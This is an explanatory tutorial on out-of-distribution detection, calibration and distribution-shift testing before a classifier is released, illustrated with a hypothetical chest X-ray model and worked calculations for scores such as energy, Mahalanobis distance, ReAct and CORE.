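# Out-of-distribution detection and generalisation checks before a classifier is deployed

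## What is tested before a classifier is released

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and developers test them by measuring the share of new examples they label correctly. A classifier that does well on this test can still do poorly in use, because the inputs it receives may differ from the ones the developers collected. Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

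Developers run two kinds of check before release because a classifier may meet data unlike its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how unfamiliar each input is, so that a person can handle the most unfamiliar ones. Generalisation checks measure whether accuracy holds on data from new conditions, such as another hospital, country or year.

In a hypothetical example, a team has trained a classifier on chest X-rays from three hospitals to label each image as normal, pneumonia or other finding. A fourth hospital is about to start using the classifier.

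### From image to label

The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings the developers adjusted during training. It receives an X-ray as a grid of pixel brightnesses. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and a layer near the end produces a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, the image's internal features. These features developed during training because they helped to separate the three classes in images from those three hospitals, and nobody chose what each one stands for.

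A final layer computes three weighted sums of the features, one per class. These sums are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into confidences between 0 and 1:

confidence in class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose one X-ray gets logits of 1.0 for normal, 3.0 for pneumonia and 0.5 for other finding. The exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1 and 1.6, so the confidences are 0.11, 0.82 and 0.07. The label is pneumonia, the class with the highest confidence. Since the three confidences always add up to 1, the network cannot assign any confidence to "none of these", so it gives even an X-ray of a knee one of the three chest labels.

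### Calibration

A softmax confidence looks like a probability, but nothing in the formula makes it one. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct predictions. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should turn out right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence. No finite test set can confirm it exactly, since few images share precisely the same confidence, so testers group predictions into bins and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the share of predictions in that bin:

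ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Say the team tests the chest X-ray classifier on 2,000 images, and that all the predictions happen to land in three bins.

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1,500 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.0300 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
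| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.0725. Comparing mean confidence (about 0.90) with accuracy (0.915) over all 2,000 images, without bins, would have hidden the problem, because the classifier is overconfident in its most confident predictions and underconfident elsewhere, and the two errors nearly cancel. They do not cancel in the ECE, but *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that the ECE does not show whether the confidences are too high or too low. The direction matters a good deal in a hospital. The smallest gap in the table, 0.04, is arguably the worst of the three, because doctors will be least inclined to double-check those images, and 6% of them are wrong where the stated confidence implies 2%.

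Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were typically overconfident, unlike a small older network they used for comparison. That is no longer a safe generalisation, because *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Calibration is also easy to improve. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one well-chosen number, worked on most of the datasets that Guo and colleagues tried. But a well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 70% of patients are normal, a program that answers "normal, 0.70" to every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell normal patients from abnormal ones.

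### What held-out accuracy assumes

Developers usually shuffle their labelled data, train the classifier on most of it and hold back the rest to test it after training. The 2,000 test images in the table were held back this way and came from the same three hospitals as the training images. The classifier got 1,830 of them right, an accuracy of 91.5%.

That figure predicts performance in use only under a condition that *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states as P(X,Y) being the same in training and in use. Here P(X,Y) is the probability of meeting an input X together with its correct label Y. If the condition holds, the held-out images are a fair sample of future ones, and the error measured on them approaches the true error as the sample grows. With 2,000 images, the usual 95% margin is about 1.2 percentage points either way. That margin covers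 chance variation in which patients were sampled at the first three hospitals, but not any difference between those hospitals and the fourth. A larger held-out set from the first three would narrow the margin but still not measure the error at the fourth.

A random split tests generalisation to data from the same distribution as the training data, which is how Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat it in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn that teams often reuse the same held-out set over many rounds of development, so information leaks from it into training and the reported accuracy becomes less realistic. They also note that images arrive without confirmed diagnoses once the classifier is in use, so a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time.

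### Four ways the data can change

The joint probability of an image X and a diagnosis Y, P(X,Y), equals both P(Y|X) × P(X) and P(X|Y) × P(Y). P(X) is the distribution of images the classifier receives, P(Y) is how common each diagnosis is, P(Y|X) is how likely each diagnosis is given the image, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of images from patients with a given diagnosis. The four kinds of shift differ in which of these change.

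| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Case at the fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic shift | P(X), and Y falls outside the known classes | The known classes themselves | An X-ray of a knee |
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A new scanner |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | A winter rise in pneumonia |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X), because the labelling rule changes | Often P(X) | A revised diagnostic criterion |

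**Semantic shift.** The knee X-ray fits none of the classifier's three labels, so the classifier should not label it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model still labels correctly, and semantic shift to test whether it can tell that it should not label. Other cases are harder to decide than the knee, because someone must first define what each class contains. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, found that earlier studies had counted receipts and business cards as unknown inputs when the collection already included them under "budget" and "resume". Nobody had published definitions of the categories. The hospital has the same problem with "other finding". A broken rib presumably belongs there, but a chest X-ray of a newborn may not.

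The fourth hospital's scanner introduces **covariate shift**. Its images have different contrast and noise, but a radiologist would still give each patient the same diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as the common causes of this shift in medical imaging. The classifier may make more errors on the new images because training fitted its features to the old ones.

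**Label shift.** Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it suddenly labels 5% of patients as having it. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. This kind of shift can still change a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is right on 95% of normal images, 80% of pneumonias and 85% of other findings. If those classes make up 70%, 10% and 20% of patients, its accuracy is 91.5%. If the mix changes to 50%, 30% and 20% in winter, accuracy drops to 88.5%, although the classifier does as well on each class as before.

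A change in prevalence also harms calibration. For example, a hazy patch might appear in 30% of pneumonia images and in 5% of the images in each of the other classes. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with such a patch has pneumonia with probability 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045) = 0.40. If 30% have it, the probability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.035) = 0.72. A classifier that learned to give 0.40 at the lower rate understates the risk at the higher one. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore calls for recalibration whenever the prevalence of a disease changes.

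P(Y|X) changes in this calculation, as it does in concept drift, but for a different reason. Each patient's correct diagnosis is the same in winter as it would have been in summer. Only the probabilities of the possible diagnoses have changed, for images consistent with more than one diagnosis.

**Concept drift** occurs when the correct label for the same input changes. For example, if radiologists revise their criterion so that a small faint patch at the base of one lung counts as "other finding" instead of pneumonia, the same image has a new correct label. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives diagnostic criteria for mental illness as another example. It also describes an extreme case: if all cats became "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", while the photographs stayed the same, no study of the photographs could reveal the change.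 Checks that use only unlabelled images cannot detect this kind of change.

When a classifier moves to a new setting, several things usually change at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain tumour model developed with a high-resolution research scanner and mostly older patients. Ordinary clinics with weaker scanners then adopt it for patients of other ages, so image quality, anatomy and the mix of tumour types all change together. Some of this coupling is mathematical. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) notes that the two products above link their terms, so a change in any one term forces a change in at least one other.

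### The same names for different changes

Authors disagree about what to call these shifts. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" and "covariate shift" as the table does. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y), which would make the winter rise in pneumonia a semantic shift. Tamang and colleagues use both "concept shift" and "semantic shift" to mean the arrival of new classes, which they write as a change in P(Y|X). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use "semantic shift" to cover both label shift and concept shift, and give a new class as an example of label shift. "Out-of-distribution" is also used inconsistently, and many papers on detection use it only for inputs from unknown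 classes.

"Concept drift" is probably the most misleading of the terms. Researchers who work on data streams commonly use it for any kind of change, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* uses the term this way, so its catalogue of concept drift detectors includes methods that compare only input distributions. A hospital could buy such a detector and it would miss the revised pneumonia criterion entirely. The formula in a test report is therefore a better guide to what was tested than the name.

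### Four questions for a release decision

A test portfolio is the set of tests a classifier must go through before release, with the results interpreted together. It needs several tests because the people who decide on release have four separate questions, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

Testers measure the classifier's accuracy and calibration on held-out data similar to its training data. If it does poorly, further testing is unlikely to be worthwhile.

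Collecting and labelling images from the fourth hospital before launch is the direct way to find out whether the chest X-ray classifier stays accurate under new conditions.

Tests also check whether the system flags inputs the classifier cannot handle. It computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to send the input to a person. It should send the knee image, but not every image from the new scanner if the classifier labels those correctly. The need to flag unfamiliar inputs therefore conflicts with the need to generalise to them, and which inputs should be flagged depends on what the system is for. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its intended domain, but a European sign is inside it even if the sign is so rare that training barely covered it. A warning about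 the rare European sign is only a stopgap, because the classifier should be able to recognise it.

Attribution tests check whether a classifier relies on the right evidence by measuring which parts or features of the input its predictions depend on. They are used to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, by using differences in age, hormone levels or diet that had nothing to do with the disease.

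## How out-of-distribution scores are computed

The hospital needs a detection score to pick out images, such as the knee, that the classifier should not label. Most standard scores are post-hoc, meaning a team can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. Some need only the logits, while others need the internal features and some training images for comparison.

In every formula below, a higher score means a more unfamiliar image. Many of the original papers use the opposite sign, which gives the same results if the team also reverses the comparison with the threshold. The logits are z₁, z₂ and z₃, as before, and h is the list of internal features that the final layer receives.

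### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score uses the confidence that the classifier already reports. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for later methods to beat:

score = 1 − highest softmax confidence

The X-ray with confidences of 0.11, 0.82 and 0.07 therefore scores 0.18. The score needs no extra data and almost no computation. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with showing that a classifier, which models P(Y|X), can help with detection even without a model of P(X), the distribution of the images.

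The assumption is that unfamiliar images get lower confidences than familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this often holds on average, but they warned against trusting any single confidence. Softmax uses the exponential function, so a small change in the logits can produce a large change in the confidences, and a network rarely splits its confidence evenly between the classes when it sees an unfamiliar image. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Good calibration does not remove the problem, because testers measure it on images like the training images, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated for the first three hospitals and still give an image of a knee a confidence of 0.99.

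Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the same score to find inputs that the classifier had probably mislabelled, so a high score has two possible causes. The image may show a knee, or it may be an ordinary chest X-ray on the border between normal and pneumonia. A radiologist should probably look at both, but only the knee image is OOD.

### Maximum logit

The confusion between "unfamiliar" and "hard to classify" gets worse as the classes become more alike. Suppose the team splits pneumonia into bacterial and viral pneumonia, which can look very similar on an X-ray. A typical pneumonia might then get logits of 8 for bacterial, 8 for viral and 1 for normal. The highest confidence is only 0.50, although the image is entirely familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, identified this problem in classifiers with hundreds or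 thousands of classes, and proposed using the largest logit without applying softmax:

score = −(largest logit)

The pneumonia image scores −8 whether or not a second class also has a logit of 8. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can assign several labels to one image, such as "pneumonia" and "broken rib". They compute a separate probability for each label instead of a softmax over all labels, so the probabilities need not add up to 1 and the maximum softmax probability does not naturally apply.

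The score assumes that familiar images produce larger logits, and not just larger gaps between logits. Softmax depends only on the gaps.

### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits into one number that keeps their overall level:

score = energy = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Energy is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. The log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes. This difference is at most 1.1 with three classes, so energy and maximum logit usually rank images similarly, but it can reach 6.9 with 1,000 classes. Energy can also include a temperature, but Liu and colleagues recommend leaving it at 1, so it doesn't need tuning.

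Take two images, A and B, and the pneumonia X-ray from the earlier softmax calculation:

| | Image A | Image B | Pneumonia X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8, 2, 1 | 3, −3, −4 | 1, 3, 0.5 |
| Highest confidence | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.82 |
| Log-sum-exp | 8.003 | 3.003 | 3.197 |
| Score from maximum softmax probability | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| Score from maximum logit | −8 | −3 | −3 |
| Energy score | −8.003 | −3.003 | −3.197 |

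Each of B's logits is 5 lower than A's. Softmax cancels that difference, so the two images get the same confidence, but their energies differ by 5. Which image ranks as the most unfamiliar also depends on the score. Under maximum softmax probability it is the pneumonia X-ray by a wide margin, under energy it is B by a narrow one, and under maximum logit the two tie.

The logarithm of the highest confidence exactly equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp, which for image A is 8 − 8.003 = −0.003. Liu and colleagues argue that this subtraction loses useful information, because familiar images tend to have both a larger maximum logit and a larger log-sum-exp. In their example with real images, a photograph from the training distribution and a picture of a house number got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

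They also give a theoretical reason to prefer energy. An energy function can define a probability distribution over images, with P(X) proportional to exp(−energy). *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that a detector can ignore the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, because it is the same for every image. Ranking images by energy would then be the same as ranking them by how improbable they are. A detector would not need a separate model of P(X), and Liu and colleagues note that densities estimated by deep generative models had already proved unreliable for detection.

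Ordinary training does not make the energy match the real P(X). A training step on an image raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, which reduces the image's energy if the correct class already has the highest confidence. This supports the claim of Liu and colleagues that training lowers the energy of familiar images. But the training loss depends only on the confidence in the correct class, which is the same for logits of 8, 2 and 1 as for 3, −3 and −4. A network could add 5 to all the logits of every knee image without increasing its loss. The link between energy and P(X) is therefore only a tendency, and a team has to test whether its own classifier shows it.

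### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN still uses the maximum softmax probability but changes how it is computed in two ways.

ODIN first applies temperature scaling, dividing the logits by a temperature T, but it sets T to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, not to improve calibration. The best value can be as high as 1,000. At that temperature, all the confidences are close to 1/K and useless as probabilities, but their order can still be informative.

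| Logits | Highest confidence, T = 1 | Highest confidence, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 0.881 | 0.3347 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 0.909 | 0.3340 |

At T = 1, the confidence depends largely on the closest competitor, so the first image looks less familiar. At T = 1,000, the order depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. The first image then looks more familiar because its average gap is 6, against 3 for the second. Liang and colleagues use a photograph of a dog to explain why this can help. The logit for "dog" is close to the one for "cat" but far above the ones for "car" and "truck". Their example of an unfamiliar image had one large logit, with the rest bunched together. A high temperature gives more weight to the large gaps between a familiar image's top logit and most of the others, and less to its one close competitor.

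Temperature cannot separate images A and B, however. Their gaps are identical, so their confidences are equal at every temperature.

The other change is to the image itself. ODIN computes how the logarithm of the highest confidence would respond to a small change in each pixel, which is the gradient. It then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence:

new image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the log confidence)

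The score is 1 minus the highest confidence for the new image, at temperature T. For small ε, the log confidence rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, even when an unfamiliar image starts from the same confidence. If the sum is five times as large for a chest X-ray as for a knee, the log confidence of the chest X-ray rises about five times as much, so two images that started from the same confidence get different scores. This step could separate A from B, because the confidence of two images with identical gaps between their logits can change by different amounts when their pixels change.

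ODIN assumes that these differences in gradient hold for the unfamiliar images the classifier will receive. It also needs values for T and ε. To choose them, Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε on 1,000 images held out from each OOD collection they tested on. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much. But a hospital often has no sample of the unfamiliar images it will receive. Lee, Lee and colleagues raised this objection soon afterwards in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for ε so that it no longer needs OOD images.

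### Mahalanobis distance

The logits summarise perhaps a thousand features in three numbers. Training shapes these numbers to separate the classes, so they can leave out other information about an image. Lee and colleagues therefore measured how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

They started by assuming that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, a multidimensional bell curve. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, the average of the features of its training images. All the classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies around the class means and how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to a class is

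d²(c) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest of these distances:

score = min over classes c of d²(c)

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ rescales the distance so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training images vary little. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with class means at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The features are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.25, respectively.

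| Point | Ordinary distance to the nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to (0, 0) | Squared Mahalanobis distance to (4, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 16 | 4²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 32 | 16 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2²/1 + 0²/0.25 = 4 | 2²/1 + 0²/0.25 = 4 | 4 |

The points (0, 2) and (2, 0) both lie 2 away from the nearest mean. But the standard deviation of the second feature is only 0.5, so (0, 2) is four standard deviations from its nearest mean, while (2, 0) is two standard deviations from each mean.

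Softmax gives nearly the opposite result. Lee and colleagues motivated their method by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the softmax form. If the two classes are equally common, the confidence in each is proportional to exp(−d²/2). The point (0, 2) then gets a confidence of 0.9997 and (2, 0) gets 0.50, so the midpoint between the classes is the more unusual point by maximum softmax probability. The second feature does not affect the confidences, because both classes have the same mean and variance there. Such a feature can still show that an image belongs to neither class. The point (0, 20) has a Mahalanobis score of 1,600, but its softmax confidence would also be 0.9997.

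The original method had two more steps. Lee and colleagues shifted the pixels slightly, as in ODIN, to reduce the distance to the nearest class. They also computed a score at every layer of the network and summed the scores, using weights learned from validation images. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), later researchers mostly kept only the features just before the logits.

Müller and Hein also describe the relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that Ren and colleagues designed for near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training images together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the ordinary score. If the two classes in the example are equally common, the overall mean is (2, 0) and the overall variances are 5 and 0.25. The squared distances to this Gaussian are 16.8 for (0,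 2) and 0 for (2, 0), so the relative scores are −0.8 and 4, which reverses the order of the two points. This happens because the subtraction cancels deviations in directions that do not separate the classes, and (0, 2) was unusual in such a direction. The variant may therefore help with an image that falls between two known diseases, but it discards some of the information that made the original distance attractive.

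### Normalised features: Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein checked the strong assumption that features are Gaussian on several large image classifiers. They measured the length of the feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian vary little in length. For example, with 1,024 independent Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all vectors have a length between 30 and 34. In some of the real classifiers, the lengths varied far more than the fitted Gaussians allowed, both within classes and between them. The classes also differed in how much their features varied, which contradicts the assumption that all classes share one covariance.

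As a result, images with short feature vectors got small distances in those networks, whether they were familiar or not. An almost uniform grey image may activate very few features and so have a short vector and a low score, even though a person would see at once that it is not a chest X-ray.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its own length before doing anything else:

normalised h = h / ‖h‖

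Dividing each feature vector by its length turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). The team normalises the training images' features in this way, recomputes the class means and covariance, and normalises each new image's features before computing its distance. In one of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, normalisation cut their measure of the mismatch between class variances from 0.26 to 0.12. It does not make the features Gaussian, and it discards any useful information in the lengths. Müller and Hein found little benefit for some networks whose feature lengths were already well behaved. A team can plot the lengths for its own training images before deciding whether to normalise.

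### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoided the Gaussian assumption altogether. They had applied a statistical test of normality to the features of each class, and the features failed it. Their method stores the normalised features of all the training images and compares each new image with them directly:

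1. Compute the new image's features and divide them by their length.
2. Measure the ordinary distance from this vector to every stored one.
3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance as the score.

The method doesn't need the labels of the training images or any assumption about the shape of the classes, but it does assume that unfamiliar images land far from the training images in feature space. This can fail for some networks, because training may have made the network insensitive to the differences that set unfamiliar images apart. Sun and colleagues stress that normalising the features is essential, and that the method works better when training has packed each class into a compact cluster.

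If k is 1, a single knee image included in the training set by mistake gives every similar knee image a low score. A larger k removes that risk but can give high scores to rare cases that belong in the training set. For example, if the training set has 30 images of a rare lung finding and k is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of a new image of that finding must show something else, so the new image may score high. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for a dataset with ten classes and 200 for one with a hundred, each with 50,000 training images. A hospital with fewer images, or very uneven classes, would have to choose its own value.

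### Clipping large activations: ReAct

ReAct changes the features and then computes an ordinary output score. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, explain its reasoning: unfamiliar inputs tend to produce a few extremely large feature values, or activations, which inflate the logits. ReAct replaces every value above a limit c with c itself:

clipped feature = min(feature, c)

It then computes the logits again from the clipped features, and a score such as energy from those logits.

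Suppose a network has three features and computes the pneumonia logit with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A knee image produces features of 2, 1 and 9, for a logit of 10.5. A chest X-ray produces 2.5, 2 and 2.8, for a logit of 5.05. The maximum logit therefore makes the knee look far more familiar than the chest X-ray. Clipping each feature at 3 changes the knee's features to 2, 1 and 3 and lowers its logit to 4.5. The chest X-ray's logit stays at 5.05, so it now correctly ranks as more familiar. The team can still take the label from the original logits, so clipping need not change any diagnosis.

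The team needs some familiar images to choose the limit, which should be high enough to leave most of those images' features unchanged. The method assumes that unfamiliar images produce such spikes. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in a convolutional network, an older type of image classifier, but not in a transformer, a newer type whose features have a different distribution.

### Combining logits and features: ViM and CORE

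A knee may have confident logits but unusual features, and another image may have the reverse. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines both kinds of evidence in one score. It splits the feature vector into a part that lies within a subspace estimated from training images and a residual that lies outside it. The score adds the length of the residual, multiplied by a scaling factor α, to the energy:

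score = α × (length of the residual) + energy

ViM uses the scaled length as the logit of an extra class, "none of these". Suppose the scaled length is 5 for both image A and image B, but the log-sum-exp of the original logits is 8.003 for A and 3.003 for B. Including the extra class in the softmax gives that class a probability of 0.05 for A and 0.88 for B. ViM relies on unfamiliar images having longer residuals than familiar ones, lower logits, or both.

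Yang and colleagues object that the length of a residual ignores its direction, which may differ from class to class. Their own method, CORE, uses the direction instead. Its name stands for confidence and residual. Let w be the final layer's weights for the predicted class. CORE splits the features into a part parallel to w and a residual at right angles to it:

parallel part = ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) × w

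residual = h − parallel part

Only the parallel part affects the logit of the predicted class. Yang and colleagues found that the residuals of familiar images in the same class tend to point in a similar direction, while those of unfamiliar images given the same label are less well aligned with it. Before release, the team averages the residuals of some training images from each class and scales each average to a length of 1. For a new image, CORE then takes the following steps:

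1. It computes the log-sum-exp of the logits, which measures confidence.
2. It computes the cosine of the angle between the image's residual and the average direction for the predicted class, which measures membership. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It standardises each measure by subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation.
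4. It adds the two results and, under the sign convention used here, multiplies the sum by −1.

In a hypothetical network with three features, the weights for pneumonia are (1, 0, 0) and the average residual direction is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Two images have features (5, 3, 1) and (5, 1, −3). Both get a pneumonia logit of 5, and both residuals have a length of 3.16, so neither measure separates them. The cosines between their residuals and the average direction are 0.95 and −0.32. If the training images have an average cosine of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standardised values are about 1.2 and −5.1. If both images also have a standardised confidence of −0.5, their CORE scores are −0.7 and 5.6, and the second image stands out.

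The two measures are not guaranteed to be nearly independent, although Yang and colleagues present them that way because the parallel part and the residual are at right angles. The residual has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but it can change the logits of the other classes, which enter the log-sum-exp. Yang and colleagues acknowledge some of this overlap, and the correlation between the measures was 0.30 and 0.40 in two cases they examined. The sum also works only roughly like the "or" they describe, in which either kind of oddity is enough to flag an image. For example, a standardised confidence of −3 is very unusual, but a membership value of +2 would bring the total to −1, which may not cross the threshold.

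### What each score needs

Suppose the chest X-ray network has 1,000 internal features and three classes, and was trained on 30,000 images. Running it on one image takes billions of multiplications. The table shows roughly what each score requires beyond this, leaving out the familiar images that every score needs for setting its threshold.

| Score | Data needed to set it up | Numbers to store | Extra work per image |
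|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy | None | None | A few operations |
| ODIN | Usually OOD images, to choose T and ε | 2 | One gradient and a second run of the network |
| Mahalanobis, with or without normalisation | Labelled training images | 1 million | A few million multiplications |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Training images, without labels | 30 million | 30 million multiplications for an exact search |
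| ReAct | Some familiar images | 1 | A second run of the final layer |
| ViM | Training images | Up to 1 million | Up to about 1 million multiplications |
| CORE | A few labelled images per class | About 3,000 | A few thousand multiplications |

Only ODIN adds much running time, roughly tripling the work. For the others, memory and access to data matter more. The covariance matrix has a million entries, and the team cannot invert it with fewer training images than features. Yang and colleagues used about 13 images per class to estimate CORE's directions for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Approximate methods let nearest-neighbour search scale to very large collections, but the fourth hospital would have to hold a vector for every patient image in the training set, or send its own features elsewhere for comparison. The first three hospitals may not agree to that. Teams that buy a classifier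 without its training data may have to use an output score or collect familiar images of their own.

### Ensembles and training with outliers

Two other approaches require extra training. One is an ensemble, which consists of several networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The team averages their confidences for each label and uses 1 minus the highest average as the score. The networks' predictions should match where the training images determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere. Suppose three networks are given the same knee image, and each assigns a confidence of 0.96 to a different label and 0.02 to each of the other two, so the averages are all 0.33. If the networks have learned the same mistaken rule, however, their predictions also match on the knee and the highest average stays high. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train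 and run as one. The "feature ensemble" of Lee and colleagues instead combines several layers of a single network.

Outlier exposure instead adds unfamiliar images to the classifier's training. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that large and varied collections of outliers are often easy to obtain, and that a detector trained on them can learn to recognise kinds of outlier that were not in its training data. For the X-ray classifier, the team might use X-rays of knees and hands, along with photographs. Training on chest X-rays continues as usual, but an added penalty pushes the confidences for each outlier towards an even split, here 1/3 for each class. After training, the team can use maximum softmax probability as before, and the knee X-ray should now get a low confidence.

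Liu and colleagues designed a version for energy. It sets one limit for familiar images and a higher one for outliers, and penalises familiar images above the first and outliers below the second:

penalty for a familiar image = max(0, energy − familiar limit)²

penalty for an outlier = max(0, outlier limit − energy)²

If the limits are −7 and −4, a chest X-ray with an energy of −6 gets a penalty of 1, and a knee X-ray with the same energy gets a penalty of 4. A chest X-ray at −8 and a knee X-ray at −3 get no penalty. The limits have to suit the network because the typical size of the logits varies between networks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which examines detection for plant disease classifiers, sets them from the existing classifier's energies for familiar and unfamiliar validation images.

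Outlier exposure relies on the network learning something from the chosen outliers that carries over to the unfamiliar images in use. A network trained with knee X-rays and photographs as outliers may learn little that helps it flag a lung disease that none of its classes covers. The outliers also must not include familiar images, because training would then push the network towards low confidence on images it is supposed to label. Liu and colleagues removed from their outlier collection every image that also appeared in the familiar data, and a hospital would have to remove any chest X-rays that had slipped in among the knees. A post-hoc score leaves the classifier's labels unchanged, but the penalty added in outlier exposure changes the network's weights and can therefore change its diagnoses, so the team has to repeat its accuracy and calibration tests on the retrained classifier.

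## Measuring a detector and choosing its threshold

Before release, the team has to measure how well a detection score separates images the classifier should label from those it should not, and then choose the threshold for sending an image to a radiologist.

### Setting up the test

The team needs a set of ID test images and at least one set of OOD test images. For the chest X-ray classifier, the ID set could be held-out images from the first three hospitals. Knee X-rays could form one OOD set, and chest X-rays of newborns another, if the team has decided that the classifier should not label newborns. The test then has four steps:

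1. Remove every image from the OOD sets that belongs to one of the known classes.
2. Set aside some OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not occur in the OOD test sets.
3. Use these images, together with some ID images, to choose settings such as k in the nearest-neighbour score.
4. Score the test images and compute the measures described below.

Public datasets often share classes. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed 2,502 images from one OOD set because their classes also occur in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. If such images stay in, a detector's score drops when it correctly treats them as familiar.

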